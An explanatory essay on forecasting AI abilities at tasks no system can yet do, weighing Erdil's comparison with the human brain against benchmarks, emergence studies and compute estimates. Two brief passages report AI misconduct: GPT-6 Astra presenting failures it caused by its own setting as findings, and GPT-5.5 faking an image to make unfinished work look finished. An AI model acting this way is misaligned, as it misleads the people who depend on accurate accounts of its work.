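# Forecasting tasks that no AI system can yet do by comparing machines with the human brain

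## Why forecasters turn to the brain when every system fails

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) try to work out which tasks machines will be able to perform, how well, and by what year. Most of them give the same test to successive generations of AI systems and extrapolate from the scores. But no AI system has yet succeeded even once at some tasks that people do every day, so forecasters have to look elsewhere for evidence about them. One possible source is the human brain, which performs these tasks with an amount of computation and experience that scientists can roughly estimate. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, argued for this comparison in two newsletters, published in December 2024 and March 2025. He calls a task that humans can perform and current AI systems cannot perform at all a "pre-emergence" task.

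Suppose a test asks a robot to find and repair a leak under an unfamiliar kitchen sink. Testers run it once a year for five years, and every robot scores zero. The flat trend is no reason to think that robots will never fix the sink, because the scores would be the same whether success was one year away or a hundred. The robots could even be improving fast, since one that has learned to open the cupboard and find the pipe still scores zero if it can't repair the leak.

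In *AI Progress Estimate*, the economist Robin Hanson reports that the roboticist Aaron Dollar told him in 2014 that robotic grasping, Dollar's subfield, had covered less than 1% of the distance to human ability in twenty years. At a constant pace, the rest would take roughly two thousand years or more. Dollar had also noticed the work speeding up, but forecasters can measure very little of that change when progress is so close to zero.

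### Compute, training, data and algorithms

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are very large sets of adjustable numbers loosely modelled on the connections between nerve cells. Training a network means showing it examples, or letting it try things, and adjusting the numbers after each round so that its output improves. Running it means using the trained network on a new case, such as a photograph or a question. Both use compute, which means calculation by computers. Forecasters count compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and they measure a machine's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). They give training compute as a total in FLOP and runtime compute as a rate in FLOP/s.

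Erdil (2024) explained in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that Epoch AI's researchers attribute any difference in performance between an AI system and the brain to compute, data and algorithms. Data are what the network learns from, such as text, images and recordings of a robot's arm. The algorithm covers how engineers lay out the network and the rule for changing its numbers during training. If a machine has as much compute as a brain and more data, but still cannot do a task that the brain can, then by elimination the brain has the better algorithm for that task.

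### Two ways of forecasting

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) separates two forecasting methods. Trend extrapolation projects past capabilities and their rate of change forward. First-principles reasoning involves estimating how hard a task is in itself, based on what the human brain can do and the resources it uses, how much training data exists in the domain, and how much it costs to tell a system whether its attempt succeeded. Erdil's argument relies mostly on the brain comparison.

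He thinks extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict the rate of progress on tasks that AI systems already do with minimal competence. For tasks that they cannot do at all, or do only very poorly, he thinks first-principles reasoning is much better. The line between the two groups is blurry. If a system succeeds on two attempts in a hundred, there is already a trend of sorts, and a forecaster could reasonably try both methods.

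Erdil made a more modest case in the December newsletter. He wrote that predictions from the brain will always be imperfect, and recommended that forecasters use them as a signal to combine with other methods, including extrapolating recent trends. For tasks that no system can do, comparisons with the brain "can be the only source of information". This may not hold for a given task, so the forecaster has to check.

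Erdil expects most of the future economic gains from AI to come from tasks that no AI system can yet do. He thinks someone who only extends existing trends will badly underestimate how far and how fast AI spreads.

### The case against extrapolation

Erdil objects that extrapolation ties forecasters to what machines can do at the time of writing. Even forecasters who allow for new abilities tend to imagine ones similar to those machines already have. His first example is *The Future of Employment*, in which the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated that about 47% of US employment was at risk from computers. Erdil quotes a passage in which they say that what computers can do depends on whether a programmer can write rules for every contingency. Neural networks then learned to do many things for which nobody had written rules.

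The quotation is a little unfair to Frey and Osborne. On the pages that follow it, they describe how machine learning was already letting computers do more than rule-based work, and they foresee algorithms that learn to write programs from large databases of code. They also recount a failed forecast by Levy and Murnane, who in 2004 found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules for a left turn against oncoming traffic. Six years later Google announced several self-driving Toyotas. Erdil has in mind the mistake of forecasting a task's future from machines' present failure at it, and *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, which Frey and Osborne wrote ten years after the quoted paper, contains a better example. In it they recalled rating journalists, scientists, software engineers and art directors as being at low risk of automation. They had thought jobs that need social intelligence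 were safe partly because the chatbots of the time were poor at basic conversation. By 2023 language models were answering questions and writing essays.

Erdil next criticizes the idea, popular among economists in the later 2010s, that AI systems are "prediction machines". Between 2012 and 2019 the dominant technique was supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples labeled with the right answer. It suited prediction tasks well, and economists concluded that AI would make prediction cheap. Systems that generate text and images came later. The label is still more accurate than Erdil allows, since a language model works by predicting the next word, as Frey and Osborne describe. But the economists guessed wrong about which tasks cheap prediction would cover.

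He also reprints a table from a 2016 article by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do at the time. The table omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, which shows how quickly such a list goes out of date. It is weaker evidence of a failed forecast, because a list of current abilities is not necessarily a prediction. Ng also qualified a similar description of AI's uses, in a Stanford talk transcribed by The Singju Post, by saying that "the future may be different."

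The most detailed example is a 2024 paper by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Erdil gives its result as a 0.7% gain in economic output over ten years and rebuilds the calculation:

- Language models could affect about 20% of US tasks, weighted by wages.
- Of the tasks open to computer vision, a separate study found only 23% worth automating at current cost. Applying that share to the 20% leaves 4.6% of tasks.
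- Automation saves about 30% of the labour cost of those tasks. Labour makes up about half of their total cost, so the total cost falls by about 15%.

Erdil converts the 15% saving into a productivity gain of 17.6% (1 divided by 0.85, minus 1) and reaches 0.8%. Another critique, *contra acemoglu on ai*, gives the paper's formula as the affected share of the economy times the average cost saving, and 0.046 × 0.15 does come to 0.7%. Strictly, this is a gain in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The abstract, which Marginal Revolution quoted in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), puts that gain at no more than 0.71%. For output itself the published paper has a larger figure, a rise in GDP of 1.1 to 1.6% over the decade, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

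Erdil accepts the sum as a reasonable estimate for a technology that amounts to better language models, but he objects to the first line, which holds the range of tasks fixed for ten years. Acemoglu did look beyond the early tasks, however. He argued that some of the later effects would come from tasks that are harder to learn, because success depends on context and has no objective measure, so he expected the true gain to be even smaller. They disagree about how hard the remaining tasks are for a machine, and data from tasks that machines already perform will not settle that.

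Hanson's survey relies more purely on extrapolation than the other forecasts. In 2012 he asked a few researchers with twenty years in their field how far the field had moved toward human-level ability in that time, and whether progress had sped up. To avoid hindsight bias, he asked about each field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier. The first answers were 5 to 10% of the distance, with no noticeable acceleration, and Hanson concluded that human-level AI was at least a century away and perhaps many centuries. AI Impacts, a project that collects AI forecasts, notes that at 10% every twenty years, the whole distance would take 200 years. The method assumes that the average pace so far will continue, and AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* adds a second assumption, that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level.

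Language shows how the first assumption can fail. In 2013 Claire Cardie told Hanson that natural language processing had come 20% of the way in twenty years, which at a constant pace leaves eighty more. Three years later Henry Kautz put the figure at 10%. Within a decade of Cardie's answer, a language model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top tenth of test takers, by its developer's account. That is not human-level command of language in every respect, but it is hard to reconcile with a field that still had most of a century to go. Kautz had also reported a noticeable acceleration over the previous five years, and a forecaster who used that report would have done better than one who used only his percentage. The form of the question also mattered. Grace (2015) pointed out in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* that experts who gave a date directly put human-level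 AI thirty or forty years off, far sooner than the fractions implied.

None of this proves that the rival method is better. Erdil picked the examples to illustrate an argument, and he didn't include a comparable list of failed brain-based forecasts. The only brain-based forecast he mentions, Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI in 2029, has not reached its date. Neither has Acemoglu's ten-year forecast, which runs to 2034. The examples also differ in method. Only Hanson's extends a measured rate of progress; Ng's table is an inventory, and Frey and Osborne were judging which engineering obstacles would last. Together, the examples give good reason not to assume that the next decade's AI will just do this decade's tasks better and more cheaply, but weaker reason to reject extrapolation in general.

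A fair test of extrapolation against brain comparison would take tasks that no system could do at some past date, collect what each method predicted for them at the time, and score the predictions. Erdil's newsletters don't include such a test. His argument is better supported by the sink example. When every system scores zero, extrapolation can't give a usable date, so another source of evidence is useful if it does better than a guess.

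### What birds proved about flight

The brain first provides an existence proof. People repair sinks, so some physical system with the resources of a human brain can direct the repair of a sink. Hans Moravec, then working on computer vision at Stanford, made the comparison with aviation in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976). He wrote that birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before any engineer managed it, and that several kinds of intelligent animal likewise show that intelligence is possible.

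Moravec drew a second lesson from flight. An aircraft with too little power for its weight is extremely hard to design, as the builders of steam-driven planes discovered. With enough power, almost any shape will get off the ground, and engineers can refine it afterwards. Moravec thought AI researchers had the same problem as the steam builders. He estimated that their computers were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at what it does best, so they spent their effort looking for clever shortcuts that might not exist.

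*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a file from the computer directory of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, objects to both halves of this argument. The critic saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would yield human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, and suspected that existing computers could already reach it with good enough programs. Both objections could be right without undermining the existence proof, because the brain shows that its resources are enough for a system organised as the brain is. Other designs may need far more or far less. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) makes a similar point about evolution, whose success shows one way to produce intelligence, which may be neither the only way nor the easiest for engineers.

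Forecasters also cannot get a date from the existence proof. People watched birds for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane. Shulman and Bostrom observe that getting from "possible" to "soon" requires a further premise about how good engineers are at solving such problems, and the evidence for that premise has to come from outside the evolutionary argument. The history of flight may provide a little of that evidence. *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, cites historical engine data showing that the date when engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight was a good guide to when people would fly. It offers the data in reply to the objection that this date should be uninformative because evolution needed billions of generations to produce a bird. But flight is one technology, chosen after it had succeeded, and it would take many more cases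 to establish a rule.

Erdil makes the existence proof more specific by listing what the brain has to work with. A neural network should be able to perform any cognitive task that the brain performs, he argues, if four conditions hold together:

1. **Runtime compute:** the network can use about as many operations per second as the brain is thought to perform, some 10^15 FLOP/s.
2. **Training compute:** its developers can spend as many operations on training as a brain performs in its first thirty years, about 10^24 FLOP.
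3. **A findable algorithm:** they have a training procedure compact enough to fit in the human genome, which a search no larger than evolution's could discover.
4. **Data:** the network learns from as much experience as a person takes in over a lifetime of learning.

The list covers the network that directs the repair of the sink, not the robot's hands, which are a separate engineering problem. In March 2025, Erdil judged that developers could already meet the compute and data conditions for most tasks, and he took the continued absence of superhuman systems as a sign that they still lacked the algorithm. The algorithm may not need to be as good as the brain's, because developers can compensate with more compute, both in training and in use. Erdil expects the first human-level systems to be built this way.

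## Checking whether other evidence exists

A run of failures is weaker evidence than it looks. If a system fails a task 100 times out of 100, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, because a system with that rate would fail 100 times in a row roughly one time in twenty. This figure is called the 95% upper bound, and it is approximately three divided by the number of attempts, except in very small samples. By the same standard, a robot that has failed to fix the kitchen sink five times in a row could have a true success rate of up to 45%.

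The rarer a success is, the more attempts it takes to see one. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the success rate. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, that chance reaches 95% only after about 30,000 attempts. A language model can make that many attempts at a short programming problem, but a robot that needs an hour for each attempt would have to work non-stop for almost three and a half years.

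These sums assume that the attempts are independent and the test is fair. A system that makes the same mistake every time has in effect made one attempt. The test conditions can also cause failures. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes the first evaluations on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing systems) made up of freelance projects. The testers evaluated AI agents, which are systems that work through a task in steps using software tools. Each agent had one hour per project and few of the relevant programs, while the human freelancers had reported taking 29 hours on average. After the developers extended the time and installed more software, Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%, so the test conditions explain at most some of the failures.

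A system with no ability at a task can still score above zero. Guessing earns about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, so a forecaster should compare a system's score with that baseline.

### Partial credit and subtasks

When every AI system scores zero on a task, the simplest remedy is to grade parts of the task separately. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, did this with work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded AI output against the requirements they would apply to an employee. The best two systems, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. But Epoch would have rejected or sent back the output on every task, so an all-or-nothing test would have recorded a zero. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six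 models, including the successors to those two, and found that none met this stricter standard.

Meeting 65% of the requirements does not put a system 65% of the way to doing the job. Hong and colleagues point out that the systems may be meeting the easier requirements. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Partial credit is informative when the remaining parts of a task resemble the ones that systems already do. Opening the cupboard under a sink is so unlike loosening a corroded nut that a robot's success at the first doesn't indicate when it will be able to do the second.

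Another approach is to compare failed attempts with each other. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, had human evaluators choose which of two AI systems came closer to completing the same project. They converted these choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players and in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. No agent completed more than 2.5% of the projects, but newer models consistently outranked older ones. A forecaster could therefore see improvement long before the success rate rose.

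Elo scores are less helpful for estimating how far AI systems are from human ability. The developers set the human score at 1,000 and calculate the gap from how often an AI system's work matches or beats the professional's. If that never happens, the data put no upper limit on the gap. The ranking shows that systems are improving, but a forecaster still can't say when they will be good enough.

Both methods depend on competent graders. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace the benchmark's human evaluators with an AI judge. The developers tuned the judge until it agreed with people that earlier models succeeded about 3% of the time. It then overestimated the success rates of newer models, giving GPT-5.5 17.9% when people gave it 6.25%, and Opus 4.8 18.8% when people gave it 8.33%, though it still ranked the models in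 roughly the right order. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of a bathroom, and a judge would have had to open the 3D model to notice. AI systems may well be poor at grading tasks they cannot yet do.

### Are sudden abilities an artefact of scoring?

Testers can measure progress in language models more directly. A language model predicts text by giving each possible continuation a probability, so a tester can read off the probability of the correct answer even when the model prints a wrong one. If that probability climbs from 1% to 5% to 20% over three generations, forecasters have a trend to extend even though all three models score zero.

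This possibility lies behind a dispute about "emergence", the sudden appearance of an ability as models grow. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the suddenness usually comes from the choice of score. Suppose an answer counts only if all 50 of its steps are correct. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will succeed about once in 70,000 attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds about once in 200, at 95% about once in 13, and at 99% about 60% of the time. Steady improvement on each step therefore looks like a long flat line followed by a leap. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found that over 92% of the emergent abilities in a large collection of language tasks appeared under two scoring rules, one of which gives credit only for an exact match.

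Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, disagree that better scoring removes the problem. They plotted the probability of the correct answer on two tests, MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and CommonsenseQA, and still found a flat stretch followed by a rise. They also note that the outcome people care about can be all-or-nothing. For example, a client either accepts a floor plan or sends it back.

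More recent evidence favours gradual change, at least for office-style text work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI performance on more than 6,000 tasks. They found broad, continuous improvement and little sign of ability jumping abruptly within narrow groups of tasks. However, they chose text-based tasks that language models can address, so their sample will contain few of the tasks in dispute here, which no system can even begin.

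Forecasters can act without settling this question. Even if every ability grows smoothly by some measure, somebody has to find that measure before the ability arrives. Such a measure is worth looking for, and the probability a model assigns to the right answer is an easy one to try first when the task has a short, known answer. It can mislead, because the most likely wrong answer may be gaining probability faster than the right one. It is also hard to apply to tasks like designing a building or repairing a sink, where thousands of different sequences of actions would count as success.

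### Trying thousands of times

When a computer can check the answers, a tester can let the model try many times. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave language models up to 10,000 attempts at each of a set of competitive programming problems. Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of the problems when given one attempt at each and 7.1% when given 10,000. An ordinary test would have scored it at zero, although it was already writing correct programs occasionally. Researchers can compare success rates this small across models of different sizes and extrapolate them to larger models. Snell and colleagues list such high-resolution measures among the promising ways to predict emergence.

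The same experiment shows the method's limits. Another family of models, Pythia, solved none of the programming problems even with 10,000 attempts at each. Repetition is also no use without a quick and reliable way to recognise a success. Human evaluators could not inspect 10,000 versions of an animated advertisement, and a robot repeating a household task that many times would wear out or cause damage, such as flooding the kitchen.

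### Fine-tuning a model to reveal a coming ability

Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further on examples of one task. Snell and colleagues found that it makes an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and that with more examples the ability appears in even weaker ones. They used this to predict when later models would manage the task without fine-tuning.

They measured a model's general strength by its loss, which is how badly it predicts text; a lower loss means a better model. They then described performance on a task with a bent line:

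performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's loss and B is the score from guessing. Performance stays at B until L falls below E, the point of emergence, and then rises with slope A. Fine-tuning on D examples moves E according to a second formula, E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C. The researchers fine-tuned many copies of a weak model on different amounts of data, fitted k, α and C to the results, and extrapolated the curve down to the few examples that a user might put in a prompt.

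To test the method, they used three language models from one family, with 3, 7 and 13 billion adjustable numbers (parameters). They made predictions using only the smallest model, saved at various stages of its training, and checked the predictions against the two larger models. On all four benchmarks, the predicted point of emergence was within 0.1 of the true one on the loss scale, which was their criterion for success. They then withheld the stronger versions of the small model to see how early they could predict emergence. The predictions worked with 4.3 times less training compute than emergence required on MMLU, and 3.9 times less on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On the other two benchmarks, they needed about half the compute that emergence required.

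This is the best direct answer to Erdil's problem, since it can forecast from models that all score no better than guessing. But it only works up to four times the compute of those models, which gives about a year's notice if developers increase training compute fourfold every year. Snell and colleagues compare the method with OpenAI's predictions for abilities that had already appeared, which worked across a thousandfold difference in compute.

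They also tried the method on APPS, a hard programming benchmark on which Meta's LLaMA 2 models got between 0.04% and 0.16% of problems right. They predicted that the ability would emerge in a model of about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this because the largest LLaMA 2 model Meta had released had 70 billion parameters. The researchers acknowledge that fine-tuning may work less well for tasks that combine many skills. It also needs examples, and it is easy to find hundreds of solved mathematics problems but not hundreds of sink repairs recorded in a form that a given robot can learn from.

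### Borrowing a trend from other models or shorter tasks

If the task itself has no trend, a related measurement may have one. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses the published scores of about a hundred language models. Models that do well on one standard test tend to do well on others, so a few numbers can summarise each model's general ability. The paper then fits an S-shaped curve relating that ability to performance on a harder task. This needs no new training runs, but some of the models have to be on the rising part of the curve. If they all score near zero on the harder task, the forecaster still has no trend to extrapolate.

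Forecasters can also sort tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model that never completes a 100-hour programming project may complete many one-hour ones, and the length of task that models can handle may be growing steadily. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) reports that the length of task a model completes half the time grew from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos, a 240-fold increase. If a model is equally likely to go wrong in every hour of work, one that completes 16-hour tasks half the time should complete a 100-hour task about 1.3% of the time.

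Mineault and colleagues tested the assumption of a constant failure rate. If it held, the task length a model completes 80% of the time would be about 0.3 times the length it completes half the time. The measured ratio has been about 0.2 since GPT-4, so success falls more slowly on long tasks than a constant rate implies, and 1.3% is probably too low. The ratio for people is 0.04. Mineault and colleagues think people do better on long tasks partly because they notice their mistakes and change course.

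All of this assumes that longer tasks are harder. That is a fair assumption in programming, but on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success, if anything, rose slightly with the time a human needed for the work. Current models finish some work in minutes that would take a person hours, such as digital art, but fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. Before using task length to forecast AI performance on a new kind of work, a forecaster should check that models fail more often on longer tasks of that kind.

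### Asking experts and counting past failures

Experts will give dates even for tasks on which every system scores zero, but their answers depend heavily on the question, as with Hanson's survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers. They gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when asked the same about every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

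Someone who has watched a system fail at a specific piece of work may have more evidence. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand his own tasks to AI in February 2026. According to Hong and colleagues, it failed all of them, and he forecast that by the end of the decade it would no longer fail all of them. Even so, experts base their opinions on test scores, trends and perhaps comparisons with the brain. A forecaster who has already used that evidence shouldn't count it again because an expert repeats it.

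In *Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson (2021) tried to estimate the probability of human-level AI without relying on expert judgement about AI's progress. He asked how likely someone should think human-level AI is if they know little more than when research on it began and that it has not yet succeeded. His method extends a rule by the mathematician Laplace, in which each failure lowers the expected chance of success on the next attempt. Davidson looked at how often other ambitious research efforts reach their goals, and settled on a chance of about 1 in 300 for the first year. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is then 1/(300 + n).

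If the effort began in 1956, the chance of success after seventy years of failure is 1 in 370 for the next year, or about 2.6% over the next decade. Davidson's central estimate was higher, at 8% by 2036. He also ran versions that define an "attempt" as a given increase in researchers or computing, both of which were growing fast, rather than as a calendar year.

The method always yields a number, so strictly speaking a forecaster always has something besides the comparison with the brain. For a single task, though, the number is hardly informative. It's unclear whether work on robotic plumbing began with the first industrial robots or has yet to begin in earnest. Two tasks that researchers took up in the same year also get the same forecast, even if one is far harder. Davidson's prior is best used as a starting point and then adjusted using evidence about the task.

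### Remote work since March 2025

In March 2025, Erdil named remote work and robotics as fields without good benchmarks. He expected that current systems would do very badly on such benchmarks, and that extending a straight line through the scores might predict full marks only decades or even centuries later. Researchers have since built such benchmarks for remote work.

For the Remote Labor Index, published in October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues bought past work from freelancers and assembled 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, animation and data analysis. An AI agent receives the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. The best agent met this standard on six projects, or 2.5%. With so few successes, the 95% range for its true rate runs from about 1% to 5%,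 and most of the differences between the early agents were only a project or two.

Less than a year later, Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard showed Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Some of the gain probably comes from better test conditions. The Center for AI Safety allowed the three newer models up to 24 hours per project, added a second agent to criticise the first one's work, and raised the spending limit to $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others. But Fable 5 did nearly twice as well as Opus 4.8 with the same kind of set-up, so the conditions are unlikely to explain the whole rise.

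Other tests give very different impressions of how far AI has come with office work:

| Test | Tasks | Basis of the score | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects, mostly visual or audio | Experts compare the work with a professional's | 15.8% |
| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law | An AI model checks a list of facts | 30% (February 2026) |
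| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | Experts compare the work with a professional's | 74% (February 2026) |
| Epoch Automation Reports | Regular work at Epoch AI | Share of an employee's requirements met | 65%, with no task acceptable |

Brand and Burnham's GDPval figure counts both the 60% of cases in which experts preferred the AI system's work and the 14% they judged a tie. OpenAI has since switched to an internal successor, GDPval v2. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its newest flagship model scored 6.2 percentage points higher on GDPval v2 than the previous one.

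A high score on GDPval doesn't mean that AI can take over the jobs it covers. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* observes that models matched experts on the benchmark soon after it came out, while the economic effects stayed small. Brand and Burnham attribute the difference to tidy tasks, which come with the necessary information and a single set of instructions, whereas an employee has to find out what is wanted, ask questions and respond to feedback. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client.

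Remote work as a whole is therefore no longer a pre-emergence task. AI systems score above zero on it and their scores show a trend, so a forecaster in late 2026 who relied on the brain comparison instead would be ignoring good evidence. Some parts of remote work may still qualify, such as playtesting a real-time game, which the Center for AI Safety lists among the work that AI systems still cannot do. There is less evidence in robotics, but Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) finds that robots can do little of general repair work even in highly controlled settings, which means they can already do some of it.

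### When the brain is the only evidence

For the brain comparison to be the only evidence specific to a task, four things have to be true:

1. People can do the task.
2. No system earns partial credit on it, even after fine-tuning or a great many attempts where these are practical.
3. No subtask is informative, because success on the parts that systems can do has little bearing on the parts they can't.
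4. No similar task has a trend that could reasonably carry over.

Mineault and colleagues surveyed the tests that leading developers publish with their models and found that these largely neglect some functions of the human brain, including learning throughout life and understanding other people's feelings. A forecaster who finds no results for such an ability doesn't know that AI systems fail at it, so the missing score isn't enough to put it on the list. The first step is to run a test.

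The third and fourth conditions also call for judgement. Someone could argue that progress in gripping objects is relevant to sink repair, or that it has almost no relevance until robots can also feel their way around a pipe they can't see. When such arguments are unresolved, a forecaster should combine the brain comparison with the borrowed trend, as Erdil recommends, and give the comparison more weight when the trend is weaker evidence.

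If people can't do the task either, the comparison gives no information. For example, nobody can name the day of an earthquake a month in advance, so we have no human example to show that a system with a brain's resources could do it, or to help us estimate how much learning or computation a machine would need.

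## Estimating training compute and data from a human lifetime

Erdil's lifetime estimate of training compute multiplies the brain's assumed speed, 10^15 FLOP/s, by the time a person has had to learn. Thirty years is about 950 million seconds, which he rounds up to a billion, so the total is 10^24 FLOP. In his earlier newsletter, Erdil gave a range of 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the brain's speed, so the estimate could be as low as 10^23 FLOP or as high as 10^25.

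Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the brain's speed. Leaving out sleep would lower the total by only about a third, and counting five years (about 160 million seconds) instead of thirty would lower it by only a factor of six. The estimate may also be too high for a single task, because it includes everything a person learns while growing up. A plumber spent part of those thirty years learning to talk and to recognise faces, and a machine that only repairs sinks may be able to skip some of that.

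Developers now use far more compute than this. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 500 times the central estimate and 50 times the top of the range. Developers often withhold the details, so Epoch AI estimated compute from test scores for several of the 33 models it had placed above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. Those estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is small compared with a fifty-fold margin.

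When AI training compute passed the estimate for a human lifetime depends on which end of the range one uses. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, found that the first models above 10^23 FLOP were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017 and which could play only Go. The first at the 10^25 scale was GPT-4, released in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. In March 2025 Erdil wrote that frontier models had passed the central figure, 10^24, "around two years ago". That date is probably too late, since GPT-4 had already used about twenty times as much compute. Training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, and counting back from GPT-4 at that rate suggests they passed 10^24 in 2021. If anything, the earlier date helps Erdil's argument, because the longer developers have had enough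 compute, the more likely it is that they lack something else.

### Why a lifetime is the counterpart of training

Erdil's estimate of training compute leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced a baby's brain, because the genome is too small to encode a trained brain. One could argue for including evolution, which would make the estimate enormous, since his upper limit for the useful computation in all of evolution is 10^45 FLOP.

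The brain has about 100 trillion (10^14) connections between nerve cells, so storing the strength of each one in a single byte would take 100 terabytes. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so carries two bits, which makes 6 billion bits in total, or 750 megabytes. That is less than 1/130,000 of the space needed, so a baby cannot inherit a full set of connection strengths. It can inherit a plan for the network, a learning procedure and, as Erdil allows, some basic instincts. On this view, evolution corresponds to engineers designing a network and choosing how to train it, and the training run takes place within each life.

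Erdil's figures for the genome are inconsistent. In December 2024 he wrote 400 MB, which is about right only if a base pair carries one bit. In March 2025 he limited the size of the brain's training algorithm to 100 MB because of the size of the genome, but he didn't show how he got from one to the other. The limit would follow if about 13% of our DNA mattered to the brain. He also mentions that a human genome compresses to 4 MB, but that is the space needed to record how one person differs from other people, which isn't enough information to build a brain. The choice between 750, 400 and 100 MB hardly matters here, because the shortfall is between 130,000-fold and a million-fold with any of them.

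A genome of this size can't list 10^14 unrelated numbers, but it can hold short rules that each set a great many connections at once, such as a rule that joins every cell in one layer to its neighbours in the next. The argument doesn't rule out such rules, and the genome has plenty of room for them. By Erdil's own comparison, 4 MB is about a million words of English, so 750 MB is nearly 190 million words.

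Such inherited rules can give animals skills with little or no practice. A foal stands and walks within hours of birth, and a spider that has never seen a web spins one in the pattern of its species. Erdil's data condition would imply, if applied to the foal, that a few hours of experience is enough to learn to walk. That is true for an animal born with most of the skill, but it can't be assumed for a robot that starts from random numbers.

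The lifetime estimate is a fair guide to the compute and data needed for training only if the learner starts with what a baby has at birth. People are helpless for much longer than foals, and a plumber has to learn how compression fittings work. But a plumber also relies on depth vision, a steady grip and a sense that the pipe continues behind the cabinet wall, and babies may inherit part of these abilities. If the inherited part is large, a machine that starts with nothing needs more compute, more data or both, and nobody knows how much more.

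### What models learn from a child's share of words

By age five, children have an adult-like command of sentence structure and have heard around 50 million words, according to research cited in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). Large language models train on trillions of words, at least 20,000 times as many.

BabyLM, a competition that began in 2023, tests what a model can learn from an amount of text closer to the amount of language a child encounters. Entrants may use up to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) keeps both limits for the 2026 round and adds a division that combines English, Dutch and Chinese.

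The usual test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right when it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores about 50%. The best model in the review, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%, and their pooled answers reach 96%.

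The models do much worse on rarer constructions. To turn "the boy who is laughing is tall" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is", the verb of the main clause, to the front. A learner who followed the simpler rule of moving the first "is" would say "is the boy who laughing is tall?" Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on less than 100 million words do barely better than chance at forming questions, and that models trained on transcripts of conversation with children did not follow the structural rule. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in the 1960s that children hear too little to work out such rules and must be born with constraints on the grammars they consider. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the experiments neither refute him nor prove him right.

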